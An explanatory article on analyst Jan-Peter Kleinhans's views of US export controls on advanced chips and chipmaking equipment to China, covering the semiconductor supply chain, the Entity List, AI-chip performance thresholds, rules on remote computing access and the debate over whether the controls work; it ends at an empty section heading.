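# Jan-Peter Kleinhans on US export controls on advanced chips to China

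## Who is Jan-Peter Kleinhans, and what do the US chip controls restrict?

Jan-Peter Kleinhans is a German analyst of the semiconductor supply chain who led chip research at the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, since renamed interface. He argues that US export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China disrupt the companies they target and, when applied broadly, also push China to build its own substitutes for foreign technology. He criticizes European governments for letting the United States set the terms of the debate.

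Kleinhans set out his view of the controls in June 2022 in his *Testimony before the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission*. The Commission, which makes recommendations to the US Congress, heard him four months before the much broader US controls of 7 October 2022, so his testimony was based on earlier measures, mainly those against the telecoms company Huawei and the chip manufacturer SMIC. His criticism of Europe comes from a 2024 interface paper, *The Missing Strategy in Europe's Chip Ambitions*, in which he wrote that the US government "has set the tone and agenda" while the EU and its member states mostly reacted.

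Kleinhans studied communication sciences in Uppsala and business informatics in Darmstadt, and joined the think tank in 2014. There he first researched why the market fails to produce trustworthy connected consumer devices, according to interface's profile *Jan-Peter Kleinhans*. From 2018 to 2020 he worked on the security of 5G mobile networks, particularly whether network equipment vendors are trustworthy. He presented that work to the Foreign Affairs Committee of the German Bundestag and the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's biographical note *Jan-Peter Kleinhans*. His 5G work led him to study the strategic importance of semiconductors.

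He headed the think tank's chip work from 2020. He wrote much of what he published there with others, chiefly his colleague Julia Christina Hess and, on China's chip industry, John Lee, but he wrote the testimony and the 2024 paper alone. When the 2024 paper was published, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the Mercator Foundation were funding the programme. The Dutch government has a direct stake in the subject because the Netherlands is home to ASML, a leading maker of chipmaking equipment. interface now lists Kleinhans as a former team member.

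### How a chip is made, and who supplies the makers

To design a chip, the first step in making it, engineers develop and check the circuit in chip design software. They often buy ready-made blocks for standard functions such as USB or Bluetooth, and they design for one particular manufacturing process from the start. In his 2022 testimony, Kleinhans said design accounts for half of the value added, more than any other step. US companies lead in design. Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm design chips and have other companies manufacture them, and three US-based vendors (Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA) essentially control the market for design software.

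A fabrication plant, or fab, then builds the circuits on a wafer, a thin disc usually made of silicon. Machines coat the wafer, project a pattern onto it with ultraviolet light and etch the pattern into the surface, layer upon layer. According to Kleinhans, the process takes more than 1,000 steps and more than 12 weeks, and uses around 300 chemicals and more than 50 types of machine. A new fab for the most advanced chips cost more than $20 billion in 2022, and the machines accounted for more than 70 per cent of that. Few companies can afford one, and many designers rely on foundries, which manufacture chips to other firms' designs. TSMC of Taiwan took 53 per cent of world foundry revenue in 2021.

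In the last step, a packaging plant cuts the wafer into individual chips, tests them and encloses them in a protective housing that a device maker can solder into a product. The work needs more labour and earns less than fabrication, so US and European companies moved it to Asia early on, mainly to China, Taiwan and Malaysia. Kleinhans expected packaging to become more important because newer techniques combine several chips to raise performance.

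The fabs depend on specialised suppliers. ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon make the lithography machines that project the pattern. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American, are among the largest vendors of other equipment, including machines that etch wafers, deposit new layers and check the results. High-purity chemicals come mostly from Japan, the United States and Europe, often from a handful of sellers. Five companies control around 90 per cent of the market for silicon wafers, and two of them, both Japanese, hold more than half.

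Kleinhans illustrated this with cutting-edge chips, which nobody can make without European lithography machines, Japanese photomasks (the stencils that carry the pattern) and photoresists (the light-sensitive coatings that receive it), and American etching machines and software. A fab in Taiwan or South Korea uses all of these to make the chip. Each is a potential chokepoint, a step with so few suppliers that they or their governments can cut others off.

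Money alone does not remove such dependence. In interface's 2024 paper, Kleinhans pointed out that a fab for advanced memory chips cannot switch to making power chips or AI accelerators, the processors that run the calculations behind AI models. A customer also cannot simply move a finished design between two foundries, even if their processes are nominally equivalent. An AI data centre needs all three kinds of chip, but Taiwan, which makes essentially all of the cutting-edge accelerators, has very little capacity for advanced memory. A new fab in Dresden would still buy wafers, chemicals and machines from Japan and the United States, and would typically send its finished wafers to Asia for packaging.

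The same holds for the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, estimated that 47 per cent of the world's chip research and development, 27 per cent of design, 12 per cent of fabrication and less than 2 per cent of packaging take place on American soil. US companies matter far more to the industry than US territory does. In industry testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, Isaacs (2025) said that US-headquartered firms hold almost half of the world market for chipmaking equipment, and that firms in allied countries such as the Netherlands and Japan hold nearly all the rest. American leverage over China therefore comes less from chips made in American factories than from American machines and software used in factories abroad.

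China's strengths and weaknesses are almost the reverse. Kleinhans described a country with a fast-growing design industry, a large packaging sector and large capacity for mature-node chips, the older types common in cars and appliances. He defined these as chips made at 40 nanometres and above. China struggled in the supplier markets, and its equipment makers were several generations behind, especially in lithography and etching. Between early 2017 and early 2022, fabs in China, including foreign-owned ones, received $94 billion worth of machines, more than fabs in any other country.

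### How a US export control reaches a factory in Taiwan

A US export control is essentially a requirement to ask permission. It covers goods leaving the United States and, as the Berlin research institute SWP explains in *New US Export Controls*, their re-export from one foreign country to another and the transfer of sensitive know-how and blueprints. Anyone who wants to make a controlled transfer must apply to the Bureau for a licence, which it can grant, with or without conditions, or refuse. For some customers the Bureau applies a "presumption of denial", which means applicants should expect a refusal, although approval is still possible.

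The Entity List restricts exports to particular customers, whereas most controls restrict particular products. It names foreign organisations that, in the US government's view, act against American national security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of doing so. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury departments adds names by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. Huawei's listing meant that suppliers needed a licence to sell it any item subject to US export regulations, even ordinary parts.

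A listing covers only the organisations it names. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the Bureau did not list Honor after Huawei sold the phone business in November 2020, and Honor went back to working with US technology companies. The Bureau can also license exports to listed organisations. It reportedly approved licences worth more than $100 billion for exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021.

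An item that a foreign company makes abroad is "subject to" US regulations if it contains more than a small share of controlled American parts. It can also be subject to them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with specified American technology, software or equipment. The rule could apply, for example, if HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, sent the design of a phone processor to a Taiwanese foundry that runs American machines.

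In May 2019 the US put Huawei and HiSilicon on the Entity List, and American suppliers then needed a licence to sell them anything. The Taiwanese foundry generally did not need one, so it could keep delivering to Huawei. Its chip was not an American product and had little or no American content. The foreign direct product rule at the time covered only goods based on certain highly controlled US technology and software, so using ordinary American machines to make a chip did not bring it under the rule.

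On 15 May 2020 the Bureau rewrote the rule for Huawei and its listed affiliates. The new version covered goods made with any of 16 categories of US technology and software, some of them low-level. It also covered goods from plants whose essential equipment was either American equipment in those categories or foreign equipment derived from such technology. According to the law firm WSGR's *Expansion of U.S. Export Controls on Huawei-Designed or Produced Items* (2020), a foreign manufacturer making a chipset for Huawei on American equipment would probably need a licence before handing it over. This applied even if the foundry was Taiwanese and the chip never passed through the United States. Shipments of certain items already in production could continue until 14 September 2020, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Addressing Foreign-Produced Direct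 Products* (2020).

The May rule left two loopholes. It covered only items Huawei had designed or produced, so the foundry could use the same machines to make a standard phone processor for another design company, and Huawei could buy that instead. It also did not cover Huawei-designed chips sent to a third company not on the Entity List.

In August 2020 the Bureau closed both gaps. The foundry now needed a licence whenever it knew that a chip made with the specified American technology or equipment would go into a Huawei product, or that Huawei was a party to the transaction, no matter who had designed the chip. Nothing changed for HiSilicon's own processor, delivered straight to Huawei, because the May rule already covered it. The same measure added more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List and replaced a temporary general licence with a narrower authorisation, according to the official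 summary in Visual Compliance's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List*.

### From Huawei to the whole of China, 2019–2023

The Bureau put Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, citing a 13-count US indictment that accused the company of breaching sanctions on Iran and obstructing the American authorities. It added 46 more affiliates that August. The listing became a chip policy only in 2020, when two rule changes made it a means of cutting Huawei off from the world's advanced foundries.

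The Bureau listed SMIC, a foundry, in December 2020, this time citing the company's support for China's military modernisation. The listing limited SMIC's access to American machines and materials for making chips in China, whereas the Huawei rules had limited the chips that Huawei could obtain from abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service, the licensing guidance restricted only technology for the most advanced production and left older generations open.

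Besides using its own export rules, the Trump administration pressed the Dutch government to block the sale to China of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which is essential for making the most advanced chips. In his testimony, Kleinhans attributed China's lack of cutting-edge fabs mainly to "U.S. export restrictions" on equipment, a shorthand that omits the Dutch role.

*The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law, calls the October 2022 rule comprehensive and earlier efforts "scattershot". Three weeks before the rule's release, the US National Security Adviser, Jake Sullivan, had given up the older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead. He said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

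The new controls applied to China as a country. Exporters needed a licence to send advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment to any Chinese customer. They also needed one for a wider range of goods if they knew the goods would end up in a Chinese supercomputer or certain Chinese fabs. The Bureau extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips and supercomputers made abroad for China, and added another version of the rule for 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List. The Taiwanese foundry in the example now needed a licence to make an advanced AI accelerator even for a Chinese customer with no connection to Huawei.

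The controls restricted people as well as goods. American citizens and companies could no longer support the production of certain chips in China without a licence, and "support" included servicing machines already installed there. Many American executives, engineers and scientists in China's chip industry resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other work. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, which run their own fabs in China, received one-year licences.

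The October 2023 rules tightened this framework. They extended the chip controls to models that Nvidia had adapted for the Chinese market and made the equipment controls more detailed. For certain transactions, the licence requirement now applied to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, wherever they operated. The Bureau of Industry and Security also added more Chinese organisations involved in advanced computing and AI to the Entity List and made it harder for Chinese design firms to have advanced chips manufactured at foundries abroad. Some plants in China that were not majority Chinese-owned received exemptions. The US government has kept revising the rules since then. In November 2026 the Bureau issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which deals with Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres overseas.

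## How did Kleinhans see the link between the controls and AI computing power?

Kleinhans thought the October 2022 rules would likely decouple the supply chains for AI and chip manufacturing further. He also argued that the rules would probably not affect major parts of the Chinese semiconductor industry at all. He gave this assessment to the German trade magazine Markt&Technik five weeks after the rules came out, and the magazine mostly paraphrased him (Higgelke 2022, *How the Chip War Affects Europe*).

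According to the article, trade with China would probably continue in consumer electronics, car chips and power semiconductors, which switch and convert electric current. This sentence comes directly after Kleinhans's remark about decoupling but is not attributed to him, so it may be Higgelke's own interpretation. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chip manufacturer, supported the general point at the time. Its experts had reviewed the rules and concluded that they did not apply to its products. Two other Chinese chip companies, Innoscience and StarPower, gave the magazine no comment.

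### How the rules define a restricted AI chip

Kleinhans is credited on one detailed account of the definition, *All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans, 2023), which examined the October 2023 rules for Rhodium Group, the New York research firm where Reva Goujon worked. Rhodium published the note as its own opinion, prepared "in collaboration with" Kleinhans, so its judgements are joint. There appears to be no published statement by Kleinhans alone on the October 2023 rules, or on whether governments should control AI computing power as such.

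The definition is based on a score that the 2023 rules call total processing performance. The score is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip handles short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by bit length puts both on one scale. The formula is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second the chip can compute D = A × B + C, a step that AI calculations repeat constantly. The factor of 2 counts each step's two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's A100 accelerator can perform 156 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992.

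Under the October 2022 test, which used a slightly different version of this formula, a chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 and also exchanged data with other chips above a set speed. The speed mattered because developers train large AI models on many chips at once, and slow links leave chips idle. The A100 scored 4,992 and met both conditions. Nvidia then released the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same score but links slow enough that it could be sold in China without a licence.

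Nvidia's workaround was legal, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. The Bureau of Industry and Security nevertheless believed that such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and in October 2023 it dropped the link-speed condition. From then on, a score of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip. A chip that scored at least 1,600 also needed a licence if its performance density was 5.92 or more. Performance density is the score divided by the area of the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuit. The A100, with a score of 4,992 and a die of 826 square millimetres, has a density of 6.04. The A800 has the same density and now exceeded both thresholds.

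The density test stops designers from escaping the rules by splitting one large chip into several small ones. Half an A100 would score only 2,496, but on half the area its density would still be 6.04, and it would still need a licence. Goujon and Kleinhans applied the thresholds to chips then on the market:

| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Under the October 2023 rules |
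|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 19.45 | Licence |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Licence |
| AMD MI250 | 5,792 | 3.76 | Licence, on performance alone |
| Google TPUv4 | 4,400 | 7.81 | Licence, on density alone |
| Nvidia L40 | 2,896 | 4.76 | Notification |
| Nvidia V100 | 2,000 | 2.45 | Neither |

Licence applicants could expect a refusal. The L40 falls just below the thresholds, in a middle band of data-centre chips that exporters could sell to China after notifying the Bureau. Goujon and Kleinhans doubted that this band offered a safe market, because the Bureau could change the thresholds again after seeing how companies adapted. They read the whole package as a signal to chip designers not to spend time or money on high-performance chips for China.

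### Why AI accelerators are hard to make in China

The thresholds limit the AI chips that China can buy, and the controls on chipmaking equipment limit those it can make. In the 2024 interface paper, Kleinhans pointed out that an AI data centre needs memory and power chips as well as accelerators. He was criticising Europe's factory subsidies, but the point also applies to China, where a foundry that learned to make accelerators would supply only one of these components.

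Like Nvidia, Chinese design companies relied on TSMC to make their accelerators. In October 2023 the Bureau put Biren and Moore Threads, two leading Chinese designers of AI chips, on the Entity List and applied the foreign direct product rule to them. Goujon and Kleinhans argued that even if the two companies wrote software to rival Nvidia's, they would still need an advanced foreign foundry to make their chips, and the listing put their access to one at risk.

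The alternative was a Chinese foundry such as SMIC, working with older lithography machines. These cannot print the finest patterns in one pass, so the foundry splits a pattern into parts and sends the wafer through the machine several times for a single layer. This is slower and more expensive, and each pass adds another chance of error. The method works well enough for phone processors, and TSMC used such machines for the chips in the iPhone XS and iPhone 11.

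AI accelerators are much larger than phone processors, so each defect wastes more silicon. Goujon and Kleinhans compared Apple's A13 phone processor, which has a die of about 98 square millimetres, to the A100, which is more than eight times as big. About 600 A13 dies fit on a wafer. If 20 random defects each ruin one die, 580 work, a yield of 97 per cent. Only 66 A100 dies fit on the same wafer, so 20 defects leave 46 working chips, a yield of 70 per cent. They acknowledged that the calculation is rough, and it assumes equally clean production in both cases, but it shows why a foundry can succeed with phone chips and still struggle with accelerators. They thought SMIC might eventually make Biren's accelerator if it had enough resources and accepted high costs and low yields. Chinese companies were also working on chiplets, smaller blocks that a factory makes separately and then joins in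 one package, which reduces the loss from each defect.

### The chips outside the controls

Kleinhans's 2022 interpretation of the controls also covered the industries they left alone. A few months later, in spring 2023, Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice* discussed those industries in much more detail, looking at where Chinese chipmakers could still grow. Rhodium prepared the report in cooperation with Kleinhans and his colleague Julia Hess, but the conclusions are the firm's.

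Some quite advanced Chinese chips scored far below the 2022 threshold. The T820, a phone processor from the Chinese company UNISOC, contains an AI accelerator that performs 8 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 64. The Journey 5, an automated-driving chip from Horizon Robotics, scores 1,024. Their designers could keep competing abroad, although they depended on foreign foundries and the Bureau could lower the threshold at any time.

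Other chips gain little or nothing from smaller transistors, among them power semiconductors, analog chips and microcontrollers, the simple one-chip computers in cars, appliances and medical devices. Foundries make most of them on older processes, and here China was building quickly. According to Rhodium Group, China had 27 per cent of the world's manufacturing capacity at 20 to 45 nanometres in March 2023, and China and Taiwan together had around 60 per cent. Counting only foundries, the two could reach close to 80 per cent within three to five years. (The note's summary gives 80 per cent as the share already reached, but its detailed analysis treats the figure as a projection.)

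China had around 30 per cent of manufacturing capacity at 50 to 180 nanometres, and Rhodium expected this to reach 35 per cent within five years if companies built every factory they had announced. It estimated that China could have around 46 per cent of foundry capacity in this range within a decade. China was due to add capacity for 900,000 wafers a month over the next three to five years, compared with 1.1 million in the rest of the world.

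Later figures are consistent with this picture. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2025) put China's share of world capacity in the third quarter of 2023 at 30 per cent for 28 nanometres and above, and at zero for 5 nanometres and below. *Thin Ice*, a May 2024 Rhodium Group follow-up by Kleinhans, Goujon and Laura Gormley, put China's share of mature-node production at about 31 per cent at the end of 2023, up from 17 per cent in 2015. Both use a broader definition of mature-node chips than Kleinhans's own cutoff of 40 nanometres.

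A country can have a large share of capacity without having a strong position in the market. When *Running on Ice* appeared, five suppliers accounted for 82 per cent of microcontroller sales, and none of the ten largest suppliers was Chinese. Carmakers also put new chip suppliers through long safety tests. Outside China, Chinese car chips were mostly used for simple jobs, such as controlling seats, pumps and lights.

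Memory chips are a more serious exception to the claim that the October 2022 rules left ordinary electronics alone. The rules restricted equipment for making advanced memory, although memory is largely a commodity that goes into phones and laptops as well as data centres. By some estimates, the Chinese manufacturer YMTC had reached almost 5 per cent of world sales of NAND flash, which keeps data when a device is off. The rules then cut it off from American tools, and in December 2022 the Bureau added it to the Entity List. Rhodium Group concluded that the controls had forced YMTC out of the competitive market for such chips.

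For other mature-node chips, *Thin Ice* called export controls "a messier option". Factories use many of the same machines for advanced and older chips, so the US government would find it hard to restrict one without the other, and it was already struggling to keep allies aligned with its controls on advanced equipment. The report considered trade measures more likely. According to CEPA's *Legacy Chips*, the outgoing Biden administration opened an investigation into Chinese subsidies for these chips in December 2024. The investigation could lead to tariffs or other barriers, which make it harder for China to sell chips to the United States but do not stop it from making them.

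### From shipping chips to controlling access

A Chinese developer can rent AI accelerators in a foreign data centre and train a model over the internet without the chips entering China. The October 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies covered their own data centres abroad but generally not chips they rented from someone else. Goujon and Kleinhans saw a "seedling" of restrictions on cloud computing in the rules, which they thought was likely to grow, and noted that the Bureau was already asking for comments on how to regulate cloud providers.

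In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau made a first attempt at broader controls with the AI diffusion rule, which would have set up tiered licensing for advanced chips worldwide. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule also placed controls on the weights of closed AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

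In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls on direct sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips. The H200 is a successor to the H100, which scores more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Under the new policy, exporters must have the chips tested by an independent laboratory in the United States and give the Bureau a list of intended remote users linked to China, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

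Dropping the diffusion rule had left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told them to keep seeking licences for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China, because that requirement predated the rule.

The November 2026 rule extended the controls to rented computing power. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, summed across all the chips involved. An H100 scores 15,832, so about 758 of them reach the threshold. The controls first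 used total processing performance to decide whether a single chip could go to China, and now also use it to limit how much computing power a Chinese company can rent.

Data-centre operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together. An operator that buys chips for local customers and later rents them to Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence at that point. Those already doing so have 90 days to obtain one. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use. The rule introduces a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Exports to American-headquartered companies in those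 countries are exempt if the exporter reports them. The rule also formally repeals the diffusion rule.

The rules on AI chips have mostly moved in the direction Kleinhans expected in 2022, but the separation is incomplete. The H200 policy reopened a route for direct sales, and the 90-day deadline suggests that Chinese companies were still using American chips abroad four years after the first controls. His view that the controls would spare much of the rest of the industry has held up better, at least for export controls on the chips themselves, though memory is the main exception. Automated-driving chips may be restricted next. The Journey 5, one such chip, was below even the lower 2023 threshold of 1,600, but Goujon and Kleinhans warned that chips of this kind might exceed the threshold within three to five years.

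## Do the controls work, in Kleinhans's view?

In September 2020, Kleinhans told MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, that export controls were an effective way to hold back Chinese companies in the short and medium term. He said they also encouraged China to invest heavily in its own industry. He left open whether they could secure the American lead over the long term.

Huawei's case showed how much damage an export control could do. The company lost access to foundries and American design software in 2020, and Kleinhans saw few ways for it to replace them in the short to medium term. Nobody could say how long Huawei would keep making powerful network equipment, and he thought this doubt was the deciding reason for the British government's ban on Huawei in mobile networks.

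He also discussed SMIC, which Washington was then considering for the Entity List. He put the foundry about four years behind Intel, TSMC and Samsung, even though the US government had treated it as a "validated end-user" since 2007 and it had almost unrestricted access to American technology. He did not mention the Dutch block on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The example suggests that access to good machines is not enough to make a foundry competitive. American controls also cannot explain most of SMIC's lag up to 2020, so the useful test of them is whether the gap grew afterwards.

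### One company or a whole industry

A year later, Kleinhans and Lee (2021) wrote in *China's rise in semiconductors and Europe* that the controls had reduced HiSilicon's market share but had done no observable harm to the rest of China's chip design industry. They thought the controls might even help the rest of the industry, because HiSilicon's engineers and capital would move to other firms and large Chinese companies now had a reason to invest in domestic suppliers. They quoted an estimate that 10 or 12 Chinese companies could design chips for a 5-nanometre process, whereas five years earlier only Huawei had designed cutting-edge chips. All of these companies still needed TSMC or Samsung to manufacture their designs. Kleinhans and Lee wrote that the effect of American pressure would depend on whether the US government took wider measures, which it did ten months later.

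In his June 2022 testimony, which also predates the October 2022 rules, Kleinhans called controls on technology transfer "highly effective (if not efficient)", but their effect on China's chip industry as a whole "debatable". Both judgements can be true, because a control certainly disrupts the company it targets, but competitors can take over that company's customers. While Huawei struggled, other Chinese phone and electronics companies grew stronger, and the chip designer UNISOC gained a substantial share of the market for entry-level phones.

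According to Kleinhans, the restrictions on Huawei and SMIC also made other Chinese companies fear that they would be next, and in early 2020 they began stockpiling chips, materials and equipment. That timing fits Huawei better than SMIC, which the Bureau did not list until December 2020. The stockpiling may have worsened the global chip shortage, but Kleinhans did not treat it as the main cause. He blamed much of the shortage on poor purchasing decisions by carmakers and other customers.

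### What the controls cost American suppliers

Kleinhans accepted that a government determined to slow China's chip industry at all costs should exploit the dominance of American and allied suppliers of machines and design software. He warned of three costs:

- Suppliers would lose sales that pay for their research.
- Chinese customers would come to see American suppliers as a risk to their business and design them out, even where trade remained legal.
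- Broad controls would speed up China's work on its own substitutes.

A Chinese factory that replaces an American etching machine with a Japanese one has designed out its American supplier without making China more self-sufficient. If it buys a Chinese machine instead, the United States loses the sale and some of its leverage.

His figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on research. China accounted for more than 30 per cent of equipment sales, and equipment suppliers spent 10 to 15 per cent of their revenue on research. A supplier with $10 billion in revenue would therefore earn about $3 billion in China and spend $1 billion to $1.5 billion on research. If it lost all its Chinese sales and cut research in proportion, its research budget would fall by $300 million to $450 million a year.

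That is an upper bound for such a firm, because it assumes that the controls stop every sale to China, including machines for older chips, that no other customer buys the machines instead, and that the firm keeps spending the same share of revenue on research. If the firm kept its research budget unchanged instead, it would have to spend 14 to 21 per cent of its remaining $7 billion in revenue on research. Design software companies are more exposed relative to their sales, since they spend more than 30 per cent of revenue on research.

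Part of this case rests on evidence from companies with an interest in the outcome. Kleinhans cited an economic analysis commissioned by the design software vendor Cadence to support the claim that controls speed up substitution. But when asked about the cost of moving chip production back home, he said that industry associations and company-commissioned reports were not the best basis for policy, according to the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on U.S.-China Competition in Global Supply Chains* (2022).

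### Keeping China dependent

Kleinhans expected Chinese chip companies to grow stronger whatever the United States and its allies did. He therefore asked policymakers whether they would prefer a Chinese industry that is mostly self-reliant but several generations behind, or one that competes successfully in some markets but still relies heavily on Western technology.

Kleinhans favoured keeping China dependent. A government can exploit a chokepoint only while the other side still buys through it, so he urged officials to look for "minimal viable cooperation" with Chinese companies even under the most restrictive trade policy. He did not say how much trade would be enough, or in which products.

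Kleinhans argued that American and allied companies had to stay ahead as well as trade to preserve the leverage. He called this "running faster", a phrase he took from TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu. He wanted governments to put research money into existing strengths, such as American chip design, instead of copying what allies already did well. He said staying at the cutting edge took 18 times the research resources it had taken in the 1970s, and that no country could manage it alone.

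The weakness of this plan is that China also decides whether to stay dependent. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes the Chinese government as buying advanced American chips while building up its own industry, so continued sales need not slow its search for substitutes. After Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing went further, encouraging companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and reportedly planning to cap imports, according to *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published in March 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS.

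China also has leverage. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reported that more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers comes from China, which also has some 90 per cent of the rare earths needed to make chips. Kleinhans had pointed to China's strength in rare earths and circuit boards in 2022, and he thought interdependence could support stability. Interdependence helped produce a truce in June 2025. China agreed to license rare earths, and the United States lifted new controls and allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. CSIS objected that both governments had used export controls as bargaining chips.

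Kleinhans wanted each measure to have a stated goal, whether national security, the resilience of global supply chains or technological competitiveness, because the three call for different policies. He recommended controls on technology with clear military uses to protect national security, but saw long-term support for research and industry as the only meaningful way to address competitiveness.

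At the hearing, Commissioner Aaron Friedberg suggested that the goals did not contradict one another and that pursuing them all would simply be expensive. Kleinhans replied that a government can spend each tax dollar only once. He used packaging as his example. Chips are easier to tamper with in a packaging plant than in a fab, which gives governments a security reason to bring packaging home. But packaging adds little value, so subsidising it does little for competitiveness.

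He also thought governments were stretching export controls and investment screening beyond security to competitiveness without a continuous map of the supply chain, which he called "fishing in the dark". Paul Triolo, whose work Kleinhans had cited when describing the choice facing policymakers, later raised a similar concern in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, arguing that controls meant for a narrow set of technologies have spread across large parts of the chip and computing industries.

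### The case for tighter equipment controls

Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, draws the opposite conclusion from the same dependence. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) calls controls on chipmaking equipment the United States' most decisive leverage over China in technology. Advanced AI and modern weapons need advanced chips, and nobody can make those chips without American and allied machines. Controls on the chips themselves would achieve little if China could make equivalent chips at home, so they also depend on the equipment controls.

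McGuire thinks China will find these machines harder to copy than almost anything else. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce its light, and contains more than 100,000 parts. McGuire estimates that a factory using Chinese machines alone could probably make only 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004. ASML's chief executive has said that China will need 10 to 15 years to match the company's most advanced machines.

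If that is right, substitution is a distant threat and the controls gain a great deal of time. McGuire argues that they have already gained some. China's most advanced factories were two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind by 2025. China's best AI chip had 20 per cent of the processing power of the best American one, and the published plans of Huawei and Nvidia imply that Huawei's best will have only 4 per cent of the power of Nvidia's by the end of 2027.

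Kleinhans worried about controls that were too broad, whereas McGuire blames the controls' failures on gaps. After American companies had to stop, Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell some machines to advanced Chinese factories and service them. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that were off limits to American firms. McGuire would therefore ban sales to China of all machines that handle 300-millimetre wafers, the size that every advanced factory uses, and extend American rules to allied suppliers until their governments match them. The ban would also slow China's growth in mature-node chips, which McGuire counts as a benefit. Under Kleinhans's test, slowing that growth would need its own justification, because most of those chips have no particular military use.

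### SMIC and the 7-nanometre limit

In 2023 Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. SMIC had used foreign machines to make the chip, although the launch looked like a defeat for the controls. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* quotes one assessment that SMIC could produce such chips at scale as long as it had ASML's older lithography machines and other advanced tools from American vendors. Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice president, expected SMIC to reach 5 nanometres with the same equipment.

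In November 2025 McGuire reported that China still could not make anything better than 7-nanometre chips at scale, and in March 2026 CSIS also described 7 nanometres as the limit. This supports Kleinhans's 2020 view of the medium term. It also supports McGuire, because the gap widened after SMIC lost easy access to American technology. CSIS also notes that Chinese chip output fell by 9.8 per cent in 2022, but this is much weaker evidence because the main rules came only in October of that year.

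The controls have done less to limit how many chips China can make. Chinese customers bought 90 of ASML's most capable older lithography machines in 2024, about 70 per cent of the company's total, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. McGuire describes this as stockpiling, which Kleinhans had reported on a smaller scale. The machines will let China expand production at 7 nanometres even if it cannot move beyond that. CSIS also cites reports that former ASML engineers in Shenzhen have built an extreme ultraviolet machine, partly from second-hand components, but a working machine is still a long way from mass production.

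### Did customers turn to Chinese equipment?

The Chinese government wanted a chip industry before the US imposed export controls. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours the controls, points out that Beijing began its big funding drive in 2014. Even with that funding, Chinese machines had only about 10 to 15 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls tightened, according to CSIS, because factories preferred better foreign machines. The Chinese share rose to 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025, above the government's target of 30 per cent. In etching and thin-film deposition, where American companies are strong, it reached 40 per cent.

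This is the best evidence for Kleinhans's warning about substitution. Once Chinese factories feared losing their foreign suppliers, they had a reason to accept inferior domestic machines and help the makers improve them. The size of the effect is uncertain. McGuire puts the Chinese share at 14 per cent in 2023, so either it rose sharply within a year or the estimates measure different things. Beijing also told companies to buy Chinese. CSIS thinks the gains probably came mostly in equipment for mature-node chips, where McGuire's argument about technical difficulty is weakest.

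### Did American suppliers lose their research money?

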